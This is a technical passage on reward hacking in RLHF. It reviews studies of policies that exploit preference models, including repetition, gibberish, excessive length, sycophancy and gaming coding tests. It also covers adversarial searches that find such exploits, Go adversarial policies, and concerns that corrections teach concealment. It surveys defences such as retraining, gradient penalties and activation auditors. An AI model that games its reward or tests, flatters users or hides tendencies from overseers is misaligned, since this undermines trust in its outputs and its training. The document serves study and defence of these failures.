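A collapsed policy also produces poor training data for the preference model. In the experiments above, both answers in a pair came from the current policy. If a share q of its answers contain an exploit, the chance that exactly one answer in a pair contains an exploit is 2q(1 − q), which is 50% when q = 50% but only about 2% when q = 99%. Most of the remaining pairs at q = 99% compare one exploit with another. These pairs do little to lower the scores of exploits relative to good answers, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between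 the two scores in a pair. Developers can avoid this by pairing the current policy's answers with answers from the reference policy or an earlier checkpoint.

#### Labelling exploits as they appear

*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an attempt by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, to improve the folk tunes that a small GPT-2 model wrote in text notation. Between November 2019 and January 2020, he ran about 23 rounds of training and rated about 7,400 pairs of tunes by ear. The policy kept collapsing into tunes that repeated a few notes.

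Branwen compiled a blacklist of these patterns and automatically marked down any tune that contained one, but the collapses continued. With a stronger KL penalty, the policy stayed steady for a long time and then failed abruptly, instead of declining gradually. He also let the policy drift far from the original model on purpose, hoping that labelling the resulting exploits would strengthen the preference model, but the policy switched to slightly different exploits. In a final blind test, he preferred the trained policy's tunes in 93 of 210 comparisons (44%, with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points), which shows no sign of improvement.

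The blacklist contained particular strings of notes, but the underlying problem was repetition in general. Branwen noted that his small preference model seemed unable to recognise the broader pattern. He mainly blamed a shortage of ratings, since OpenAI had used up to 60,000 for some earlier language tasks. He also compared unrelated tunes, and each rating would have been more informative if he had compared two continuations of the same opening. About 71% of the 25,508 ratings in his final dataset were automatic, so the preference model may have learned more about broken notation than about music.

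The ratings may still have had some effect. Early runs diverged within about 3,000 steps, while some later ones lasted 9,000. But Branwen also changed other settings, and the longer runs did not produce better tunes.

#### Searching for exploits with a second policy

Developers need not wait for the main policy to find an exploit. In Adv-RM, the method in Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, a separate adversarial policy searches for answers that one preference model overrates. A second preference model stands in for the true reward. After rescaling both models' scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the researchers give the adversary a reward of

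r₁ − λ · r₂

whenever the target model's score r₁ is above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Any answer below that threshold earns less than any answer above it. The weight λ on the second model's score r₂ is between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, an answer that the target scores 1 and the second model scores −3 earns 31, while an answer with scores of 3 and 0 earns only 3. The adversary therefore looks mainly for answers that the second model scores very low, as long as the target still scores them above average.

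The researchers kept the answers on which the models disagreed most and paired each with an above-average ordinary answer. They labeled the ordinary answer as better without asking human raters. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new preference model from scratch and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

They also attacked three large public preference models. Human judges confirmed that the adversary's answer was worse in 100% of pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation. These exploits hardly worked on the other models, partly because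 the search selects answers that a second model scores low. The human judgements also show that automatic labels can be unreliable, since about a fifth of the pairs for the largest model would have had a wrong or at least doubtful label.

Policies trained against the improved preference models kept outperforming their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained in the usual way. Their best results were only slightly better, so the main benefit is more room for error in deciding when to stop. The new preference model's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of ordinary comparisons, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so that benchmark would hardly have revealed the difference.

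Bukharin and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter. Giving the two models' scores equal weight cut the search's success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero. Adding far more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Training the two adversaries accounts for 384 of the extra 448 hours, so using a smaller adversary would be the obvious way to reduce compute.

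#### Making exploits by editing answers

Misspelling words in an answer or inserting an unrelated sentence almost never improves it, so these edits should not raise its score. Developers can therefore generate training examples by making such edits, without annotators or a second preference model. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this on preference models and on two kinds of search-engine model that score how relevant a text is. When an edited answer outscored the original, they added a penalty equal to the square of the difference times a chosen weight. If the original scores 2.0, an edited version that scores 2.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 times the weight, and one that scores 1.5 gets none.

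The combined method uses random changes to characters and words, token swaps chosen with the model's gradients, inserted sentences, and small shifts in each token's numerical representation. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter preference model. For the first three attacks, success means edits made a rejected answer outscore the preferred one within 512 search steps. The numbers in brackets are the average number of steps, counting failures as 512. For inserted sentences, success means any rise in the preferred answer's score.

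| Attack | Ordinary training | Combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to characters and words | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Token swaps chosen with gradients | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Plausible word swaps from a language model | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| Inserted unrelated sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% |

Training against one attack gave inconsistent protection against others. For example, training against shifts in the tokens' numerical representations did not reliably help against inserted sentences. Combined training usually gave the strongest protection, but it barely reduced the success rate of plausible word swaps, the attack closest to normal writing.

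Even so, the adversarially trained preference models were better to train against. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies and had an AI judge compare their answers. Policies trained against the adversarially trained models won about 46% of comparisons with policies trained against an ordinary one, and lost 39% to 43%. They also stayed closer to the reference policy. A more heavily trained preference model fitted ordinary comparisons worse than the one without adversarial training, but produced better policies. Developers should therefore judge such training by the policies it produces as well as by the preference model's accuracy.

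#### Lowering scores without new labels

Pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET) uses neither new labels nor known exploits. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary preference model and adjust it to minimise

score of the policy's best-of-n answer − score of a reference answer + β · misfit to the comparisons

This is a version of the pessimistic objective without a KL penalty. Here β sets how closely the preference model must fit the comparisons. At each step, the policy generates 64 answers, and the update lowers the preference model's score for the highest-scoring one relative to its score for the reference answer. Best-of-n sampling gives the policy's best response directly, so there is no need to train a second network alongside the preference model.

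The researchers then trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarise Reddit posts, with and without a KL penalty. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each policy's summaries to human-written ones, with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Preference model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| After PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

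PET prevented a disastrous failure when there was no KL penalty. But its best result was about the same as using an ordinary preference model with a KL penalty, which is much simpler to set up. Combining PET with a KL penalty was worse than using either alone. PET had a clearer advantage in a test that rewarded continuing film reviews in a positive tone. It scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

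Most surprisingly, the protection extended to a PPO policy that reached a KL divergence of 114, whereas best-of-64 sampling has a divergence of only about 3.2 from the policy that writes the samples. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for best-of-n policies that the data cover well, but this does not explain the PPO result. Developers would need to test whether the protection holds for larger models. Like other pessimistic methods, PET can penalise excellent but unfamiliar answers, so it is most attractive when collecting new labels is impossible.

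### How far the policy may move between updates

The preference model should be retrained when an exploit is common enough to appear in the answers that annotators see but does not yet dominate the policy. Suppose each round labels 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 answers. Annotators have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit at least once if it occurs in about 0.15% of answers. If its odds double every 100 training steps (an invented figure), it will appear in half of the policy's answers about 940 steps later. Retraining every 500 steps would usually catch it before then, but with retraining every 6,000 steps, it could easily spread to nearly all answers before anyone saw it.

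One example of an exploit is seldom enough to correct a preference model. When the exploit reaches 5% of answers, about 95 of the 1,000 pairs compare it with an ordinary answer, which is much more useful than a single example. In this example, the policy is then about 425 steps from writing the exploit half the time. Developers can estimate the real doubling time by counting how often a known exploit appears in answers from saved checkpoints. A fixed interval between updates is risky because exploits spread at different speeds.

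Continuous co-training makes the interval between updates much shorter. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains a process reward model alongside a generator of faulty reasoning steps. The two networks take turns, each training for five gradient steps while the other is frozen. Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model doesn't forget errors it has learned to catch. Pooling comparisons across RLHF rounds similarly keeps examples of old exploits in the training data.

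The system also keeps each reward between −1 and 1 so that a single extreme score can't dominate an update. The scorer receives 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator receives 1 if its error passes as correct, 0 if the scorer catches it, and −1 if the altered step is still correct. Both networks use optimistic updates to counter cycling, along with KL penalties and a bonus for randomness.

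According to the paper, language models solved on average 3.4 percentage points more mathematics problems when this scorer guided their search than when the strongest earlier scorer did. A plain average over the paper's five main benchmarks gives gains of about 2 to 3 points over ReST-MCTS, the main earlier scorer. The comparison is between complete systems, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came from the five-step alternation, the old errors or the optimistic updates. The labels come from an automatic comparison with a known correct solution. Open-ended answers have no such solution, so using this schedule for a preference model would mean relying on an AI judge for the labels.

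The paper's convergence argument also does not establish that the schedule is safe. According to the argument, the game is stable because KL penalties make each player's objective curve strongly downward in its own policy. In a general-sum game, the penalties also have to be strong compared with the players' influence on each other. Suppose one player chooses x to maximise 2xy − ½x² and the other chooses y to maximise 2xy − ½y². Each objective curves downward in its own player's variable, but gradient steps from x = y = 1 move both players ever further from the equilibrium at zero. The paper does not claim that its training finds an equilibrium.

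Adam Gleave, who heads the non-profit research organisation FAR AI, has suggested a more cautious schedule. Developers would train a trial policy against the current preference model and have people label its answers. They would then return the policy to its last checkpoint and train it again with the corrected preference model, repeating this until the model's scores agreed with the labels. Ideally, the policy that developers keep would never be rewarded for an exploit. Gleave expects this to need many more samples than ordinary RLHF. The restarts that worked best for Wolf and colleagues resemble an extreme version of this schedule, in which the policy returns to the beginning each time.

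### Whether fresh labels are enough

In the comments on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* (2023), Gleave and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed about how serious exploitation is. Greenblatt regards it as a problem of sample efficiency. When a policy finds an exploit, people see it in the answers they label and mark it as bad, and the retrained preference model stops rewarding it. The preference model only has to be right about the answers that the current policy writes. A preference model that is easy to exploit needs fresh labels more often, but companies already have strong commercial reasons to reduce the cost of labelling, and Greenblatt expects larger models to need fewer labels.

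Gleave largely agrees about ordinary RLHF with regular human feedback. He writes that, at worst, training will not converge and the policy will move from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. He expects training to work with enough data and some tuning, but is less confident that the amount of data will stay affordable.

Gleave is concerned about how the number of labels grows. Suppose a preference model has 20 separate quirks, and an exploit can use any combination of them. The model needs corrections for about 20 quirks if it learns about each one separately, but for about a million combinations if it has to see every one. Gleave points out that in the second case a preference model would hardly be worth having, because people might as well judge the policy's answers directly.

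The evidence is mixed on whether preference models generalise from corrections. Wolf and colleagues substantially reduced overoptimisation with only 1,000 new comparisons per round, and Bukharin and colleagues' search method, Adv-RM, stopped finding exploits after two rounds of about 1,000 pairs. Both results suggest that preference models generalise reasonably well, although a different kind of attack might still succeed after Adv-RM fails. Branwen's policy, however, escaped each correction with a small variation. His model was far smaller than current ones and his data had several other problems, so this is weak evidence about modern systems.

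#### Repeated repairs to Go programs

Go programs provide a harder test. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), which Gleave co-authored, describes adversaries that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, without playing well. One strategy led KataGo to build a large ring of stones that it wrongly evaluated as safe, and the adversary then captured the ring. According to *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, people can learn this strategy and use it without a computer's help.

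KataGo's lead developer and the research team both tried training KataGo on games against the adversaries, but neither removed the weakness. One commenter compared the result to squeezing a balloon, with each repair moving the vulnerability somewhere else. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), a follow-up study led by Gleave and described in Scientific American, tested three defences, including repeated rounds of adversarial training. None of them withstood newly trained adversaries.

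This supports Gleave's view on the number of corrections. The rules of Go determine the winner of every game, so KataGo had plenty of correct labels to train on. Scarce or mistaken feedback therefore cannot explain why the weakness persisted. If repeated correction is this difficult in Go, developers should not expect a few rounds of human labels to make a preference model robust to every possible answer.

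But Greenblatt doesn't think that RLHF needs a completely robust preference model. A Go program has to face any opponent and can be defeated by one reliable exploit, whereas a preference model only has to guide one policy for a limited time, and a KL penalty can discourage that policy from producing strange text. RLHF succeeds if the finished policy is good. Experiments by Tamber and colleagues support this distinction, because their best preference models produced better policies even though they were still easy to fool with enough search. Go is therefore good evidence against complete robustness but much weaker evidence against ordinary RLHF.

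#### When people cannot recognise the exploit

Greenblatt's argument requires annotators to notice that an exploit is bad. He recognises this and says RLHF needs people to be robust to the policy even if the preference model is not. When annotators prefer a confident wrong answer, retraining on fresh labels reinforces the error.

None of the retraining experiments above tests this properly. A gold model's score is the true reward by definition, and Branwen was rating tunes by his own taste. Most of the exploits that Adv-RM found, such as gibberish and missing punctuation, are also easy for a person to see, unlike a subtle error in a long proof or a large program.

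For tasks too complex for people to judge directly, researchers hope to get help from AI systems, for example by having two of them debate an answer. Greenblatt thinks the sample-efficiency argument applies there too. Gleave doubts it, because the helper may be exploitable and no person can supply the correction. He sees a possible solution if annotators, or a model that imitates them, reliably answered "I don't know" to suspicious cases, since developers could then send those cases through a more thorough process. Detecting such cases is still difficult, though perhaps easier than scoring every answer correctly. The same problem arises when an AI judge supplies the labels for retraining.

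#### Whether exploitation leaves lasting damage

The two researchers also disagree about how rewarding exploits during training affects a policy. Greenblatt expects that occasionally rewarding them will have little effect on the policy's general behavior. Gleave worries that later corrections might teach the policy to hide a bad tendency better instead of removing it, although he says he finds either outcome plausible.

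In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, policies that continued without a restart carried damage from one round to the next, even with a newly trained preference model. The likely cause was lost entropy, which is much less worrying than concealment, and restarting the policy fixed it. Højmark and colleagues' finding that later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference more often is closer to Gleave's concern. But they did not compare runs in which developers corrected exploits with runs in which exploits never arose, so they cannot tell whether repeated correction causes the effect.

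For tasks that people can judge well, Greenblatt's view fits the evidence better. A few rounds of retraining make exploitation manageable if the data is pooled and the policy restarts or returns to a sound checkpoint, though the preference model still isn't robust. Developers could test Gleave's concern about cost by recording how many new comparisons each round needs to bring exploits below a fixed rate, such as 1% of the policy's answers. A steady or falling number would mean the preference model is generalising from its corrections. If the number keeps rising, the model is probably learning exploits one at a time, and more labels of the same kind won't be worth their cost.

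## Detecting exploitation during a run and steering away from it

Fresh labels show whether retraining is working, but they arrive only between rounds, and the policy can change a lot in the meantime. Developers therefore also need signals they can read at every training step. One is the score from a second preference model, if its errors differ from the first one's. Another is the length of the policy gradient, called the gradient norm, which training already computes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward landscape. They tested whether keeping the gradient small steers a policy away from them.

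### From a small gradient to an accurate preference model

Ideally, the policy would maximise its proxy reward minus the preference model's loss on the policy's own answers. But measuring that loss takes new labels at every update, so Ackermann and colleagues substitute the squared gradient norm. Their argument has three steps:

1. Penalising the gradient norm steers training toward flat maxima, where small changes to the weights hardly lower the expected proxy reward.
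2. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely writes two nearly identical answers with very different scores.
3. If similar answers deserve similar rewards, such pairs are errors, so a policy that writes fewer of them stays where the preference model is more accurate.

The last step has an exact form. Suppose that two answers are at most a distance δ apart, and that the true reward is Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let P be the share of answer pairs that are this close but have scores more than K apart. If K is greater than Lδ, then

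extra Bradley-Terry loss ≥ 2 · (sigmoid(K) − sigmoid(Lδ))² · P

where "extra" means above the loss that the true reward would have. For example, if Lδ = 1 and K = 3, people would choose the better answer at most 73% of the time, while the preference model predicts at least 95% for the one it favours. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the extra loss is at least 0.01. This is a weak bound, and it works in only one direction. Sharp pairs show that the preference model is wrong, but a lack of them doesn't show that it is right.

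The second step assumes a Gaussian policy with noise of fixed size, as in the robot experiments. Changing the policy's weights moves its mean output. If no small change lowers the expected reward much, the proxy reward can't be very steep near that mean. The proof also assumes that the slope of the proxy reward changes gradually, so the reward can't be very steep at nearby outputs either. The guarantee is weaker for a noisier policy, because averaging over the noise can make the expected reward flat even where the proxy reward itself is steep.

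Language models don't meet these assumptions, since text has no natural distance. Ackermann and colleagues suggest comparing the model's internal representations of two answers, so that rewordings count as close, but they don't test this distance. Images fit the theory better. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* tracked how far a preference model's score fell under a nearly worst-case small change to each image. As this drop grew during training, ratings from two other preference models fell, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. The drop and the ratings may each be changing with the length of training, so the correlations are only suggestive.

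The first step can also fail, because the slope is zero at the top of even a sharp peak. In the earlier hill-and-spike example, a penalty of 0.005 times the squared slope is at most 0.002 on the hill but reaches 6.6 on the side of the spike, more than twice the spike's height. The penalty would turn back a policy that approached the spike gradually, but it would not move one already at the top.

### Sharpness and accuracy during training

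To see whether these quantities move together in practice, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. They estimated sharpness by trying 32 random changes to the weights and recording the largest drop in expected proxy reward. They measured the preference model's current loss on new pairs of the policy's summaries, labelled by a gold model.

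At regular intervals, typically every 200 steps, the researchers reset the reference for the KL penalty to the current policy, without changing the policy itself. After each reset the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the preference model's loss all fell.

This doesn't prove that flatness causes accuracy, because all three could depend separately on the time since the last reset. A policy whose answers become more alike also has a smaller gradient, whatever their quality. A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers varied the strength of a gradient penalty directly. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, stronger penalties gave a lower preference-model loss. A strong enough penalty reduced the loss below its starting level, which neither a KL penalty nor reference resets did.

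Reference resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries for three of four models:

| Policy | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The fourth model had the highest win rate without resets, so it may have had less exploitation to prevent. Resets also did not consistently help DPO.

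It is unclear why resets work. The formula for the optimal policy implies that each round multiplies an answer's odds by e^(r/β), so k complete rounds have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of β/k. But none of the weaker fixed penalties that Ackermann and colleagues tried on the smaller Pythia model did as well as resets. Reducing the penalty in stages helped, but not as much. They credit the implicit regularisation of gradient descent, which has time to act after the reward levels off. They also suggest that each new reference keeps the policy close to good answers it has already found, which would explain the benefit even if flatness had nothing to do with accuracy.

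### Penalising the gradient directly

A more direct method is to maximise

J − (γ/2) · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Ackermann and colleagues estimate it from two ordinary gradients:

1. Sample and score a batch of answers, then compute the gradient g₁ of the loss, −J.
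2. Move the weights by ε · g₁, which makes the loss slightly worse, and compute a second gradient g₂ from the same answers.
3. Restore the original weights and give the optimiser g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε.

On a steady slope, g₂ is almost equal to g₁ and the update is the usual one. At the foot of a spike, the slope steepens in the direction of the climb. g₂ is measured slightly further down, so it is smaller than g₁, and the correction weakens or reverses the step. In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to g₂ and each update used the gradient measured at slightly worse weights.

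Reusing the answers in step 2 introduces a small bias, but sampling new ones nearly doubled the running time and gave a lower best win rate (53.0%, compared with 58.4% when reusing them, with one run per setting). The penalty itself adds little to the running time. In one set-up, it lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

The table shows results with Qwen2.5 policies. AlpacaFarm contains everyday instructions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. For AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the training comparisons and judged the final answers against reference answers. For one GSM8K column, the reward came mainly from a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge that was given the correct answer, and for the other, from rules that checked the policy's answer.

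| Training | AlpacaFarm win rate, 3 billion parameters | GSM8K accuracy with AI judge, 1.5 billion | GSM8K accuracy with rules, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 44.2% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 49.2% | – | – |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

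The collapse to 1.9% shows how badly a policy can exploit even a judge that is given the correct answer. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the answers filled with brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient norm rose as true accuracy began to fall. This timing is the best evidence that the gradient norm can serve as a warning of exploitation.

The comparison with the KL penalty is less certain. The researchers did not tune the strength of either penalty for GSM8K, so a better KL coefficient might have narrowed the gap. They tuned both on AlpacaFarm, but the 3-billion-parameter result comes from one run. They also stopped each run early according to its win rate, so the figures don't show that a longer run would have avoided exploitation. At 1.5 billion parameters, they repeated the whole pipeline three times. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage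 points, but reference resets did best with the most accurate preference model.

Some of the benefit may have little to do with exploits, since the gradient penalty also helped when rules checked the answers, which leaves much less to exploit. On MATH, a harder set of problems, ordinary training raised accuracy on the most difficult categories from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, but accuracy then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With the gradient penalty, it reached 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues describe ordinary training's focus on easy questions as a form of reward hacking. That is a loose use of the term, and more stable optimisation would explain the result just as well.

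### Broad exploits and narrow correct answers

A false maximum can be flat. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could then favour the exploit and even cause reward hacking, while a low gradient norm would be a misleading sign that the run was safe. They say they did not see this in their experiments and know of no proxy reward with such a maximum.

But the broad exploits described earlier look like good candidates, including the preference for longer answers and the empty promises that Tiwari and colleagues' policy wrote. The AlpacaFarm experiments capped answers at 106 tokens, so they could hardly have revealed a length exploit. Developers who rely on the gradient penalty should check for these broad biases separately, for example by comparing scores on answers of equal length.

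Conversely, a correct answer can sit on a sharp peak. Changing one digit can make a solution wrong, so the true reward may not be Lipschitz. Ackermann and colleagues concede that the Lipschitz assumption depends on how one measures distance. They consider it reasonable in a "semantic space", where two phrasings of the same solution are close together. This helps with differences in phrasing, but a proof and a copy with one wrong sign might also be close in that space.

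The accuracy figures suggest that the problem was not serious for school mathematics, where many different texts can express a correct solution. However, the regularised policy was slightly worse at following the required format, which was the part of the task that demanded exact text. For tasks where a single character matters, such as some code, developers should test whether the penalty lowers the pass rate before they rely on the penalty.

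The gradient norm is also an ambiguous warning, so a rise is a reason to check a trusted score but doesn't prove exploitation. In the earlier example with one rare good answer, the gradient for that answer's logit grows from almost nothing to 0.25 as the answer's probability rises to one half, and it would grow the same way for an exploit. The norm can also jump after a reference reset, as it did in the Pythia run.

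Developers should record the gradient norm before clipping, because clipping hides large values. They should compare it only between steps with the same batch size, because smaller batches add more sampling noise. The published runs used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores, so the curves may look different in ordinary GRPO.

### Discounting scores that could easily reverse

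The gradient penalty doesn't identify which answers have unreliable scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), which assesses each answer separately. It gives less weight to answers whose advantage, the answer's score minus its group's average, would change sign after a small change to the preference model. An error in the size of the advantage makes the policy learn too fast or too slowly, but an error in its sign makes a bad answer more likely or a good one less likely.

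The last layer of a preference model computes the score as a weighted sum of features h. If those weights move by a distance of at most ε, the advantage A changes by at most ε · ‖h − h̄‖, where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

and SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose ε is 0.25. An answer with an advantage of 2 and a feature distance of 4 has Δ = 0.5, so its advantage shrinks to 1. An answer with an advantage of 0.4 and a distance of 2 has Δ = 0.2, so its advantage becomes −0.1 and the update reverses direction. The method sets ε in each batch so that a chosen share of answers, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, falls below it.

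With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy on the Reddit task, SignCert-PO won 60.0% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 21.0% for ordinary training and 49.2% for DPO. The sign of the advantage also disagreed with the gold model less often throughout training. But ordinary training peaked at 55.8% before declining, so stopping it at its peak would have recovered most of the difference. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, SignCert-PO won 66.0%, about the same as ordinary training (66.9%) and well below another method, BSPO (78.3%). The researchers chose every method's settings by its gold-model win rate on the evaluation prompts, which developers without a gold model could not do.

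SignCert-PO still needs the KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. The method combines well with retraining the preference model during the run. Retraining alone raised the win rate of ordinary training to 57.6%, and using both methods gave 62.3%, but each of these results comes from a single run.

Most of the gain seems to come from discounting near-ties. When Ono and colleagues weighted answers only by the size of the advantage, the win rate was 54.3%, and this weighting accounted for 33 of the 39 points gained. The method may therefore miss an exploit that the preference model confidently overrates, because a small change to the model's last layer may not flip the sign of the advantage, and the exploit then keeps most of its weight.

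### Auditing the preference model's activations

Confident errors need a different kind of check. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains an auditor, a small network that reads the preference model's internal activations and estimates the probability *a* that an answer is genuinely good. An adversarial policy generates the exploits. Its reward is the proxy reward plus a multiple of log *a*, which pushes it towards high-scoring answers that the auditor accepts.

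The auditor learns to separate the adversary's answers from ones that annotators preferred. Some of the adversary's answers may be good, so the researchers select those that score higher than the preferred answer and also move the activations in an unusual direction. The usual direction is from the rejected answer's activations to the preferred answer's.

The developers' own policy then trains on the gated reward r · a^γ, with γ between 2 and 3. With γ = 2, an answer that the auditor rates at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one rated at 0.21 keeps 4%. The gate only works for positive scores. If an exploit rated at 0.21 scored −4, the gate would raise its reward to about −0.2. Since Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, developers would have to rescale them to be positive first.

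Beigi and colleagues tested three exploits: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length, and gaming the tests in coding tasks. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Average length in tokens | Rate of gaming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
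| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| PPO after retraining the preference model on the adversary's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| PPO with the auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Helpfulness and coding accuracy stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. In the comparison with retraining, both methods used the adversary's answers, so the auditor itself must have helped. The length result suggests that an auditor can catch broad exploits, which a gradient penalty may miss. But the policy still gamed the tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

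Among answers with similarly high scores, the auditor gave an average of 0.89 to genuine ones and 0.21 to exploits. With its reported error rates of 4% to 9%, it should rate a random genuine answer above a random exploit at least 85% of the time, but the paper's figure is 79% to 84%. The error rates and this figure probably come from different test answers, so developers should measure the error rates on their own data.

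An auditor also needs training examples of the right kind of exploit. An auditor trained on sycophancy detected excessive length fairly well, and vice versa, scoring 75% to 77% on the same measure. Transfer to or from test gaming gave only 55% to 62%, where 50% is chance. Beigi and colleagues add that the method can miss errors in the preference data and exploits whose activations resemble those of preferred answers. The method also assumes a frozen preference model. Retraining that model changes its activations, so developers would probably have to retrain the auditor each time.

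During training, the auditor and the adversary could cycle, each adapting to the other's latest changes. To prevent this, the adversary trains against a slowly moving average of past auditors, so a change in the auditor takes about 140 updates to reach half its effect. The auditor also trains partly on a store of 1,000 exploits that had fooled it. Cutting the store to 250 raised the final rate of test gaming from 18.4% to 25.0%.

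### Reading the symptoms of a run

Each symptom below has more than one possible cause. The checks are much easier if developers set aside a fixed group of prompts before the run and save the policy's answers to them at every checkpoint. "Gold score" here means any score that developers trust more than the proxy reward, including human ratings.

| What is seen | Likely cause | Check that separates it from other causes | First remedy |
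|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rises while the gold score falls | The policy has found an exploit | Have people compare current answers with those from the last checkpoint before the fall. If they prefer the current ones, the gold score is wrong instead | Return to that checkpoint, label the exploit against ordinary answers and retrain the preference model |
| Gradient norm rises | The policy is climbing a sharp exploit, or learning something useful | Look at the gold score over the same steps. A fall suggests an exploit, and a rise suggests real learning. Rule out a recent reset or retraining | If the gold score is falling, return to the checkpoint before the rise and add a gradient penalty or a stronger KL penalty |
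| Reward variance is near zero | The policy's answers have become alike, or the preference model barely separates different ones | Score varied answers from the reference policy. If their scores spread out, the policy has collapsed. If not, the preference model is the problem | For a collapsed policy, return to a checkpoint with more varied answers. Otherwise, collect comparisons of the current policy's answers |
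| Scores oscillate after each retraining | The preference model forgets old exploits, or the two models are cycling | Score the same saved answers with every version of the preference model. If an old exploit regains its lead over good answers, the model is forgetting. If all scores for a prompt shift equally, only the zero point has moved | Pool comparisons from all rounds, then make smaller updates if the oscillation continues |
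| Proxy reward is high and the gradient norm low, but people like the answers less | The policy has settled on a broad exploit, such as length or a confident tone | Compare scores for pairs that differ mainly in the suspected feature. If the feature alone raises the score, the preference model is biased | Add comparisons in which the answer with that feature is worse |
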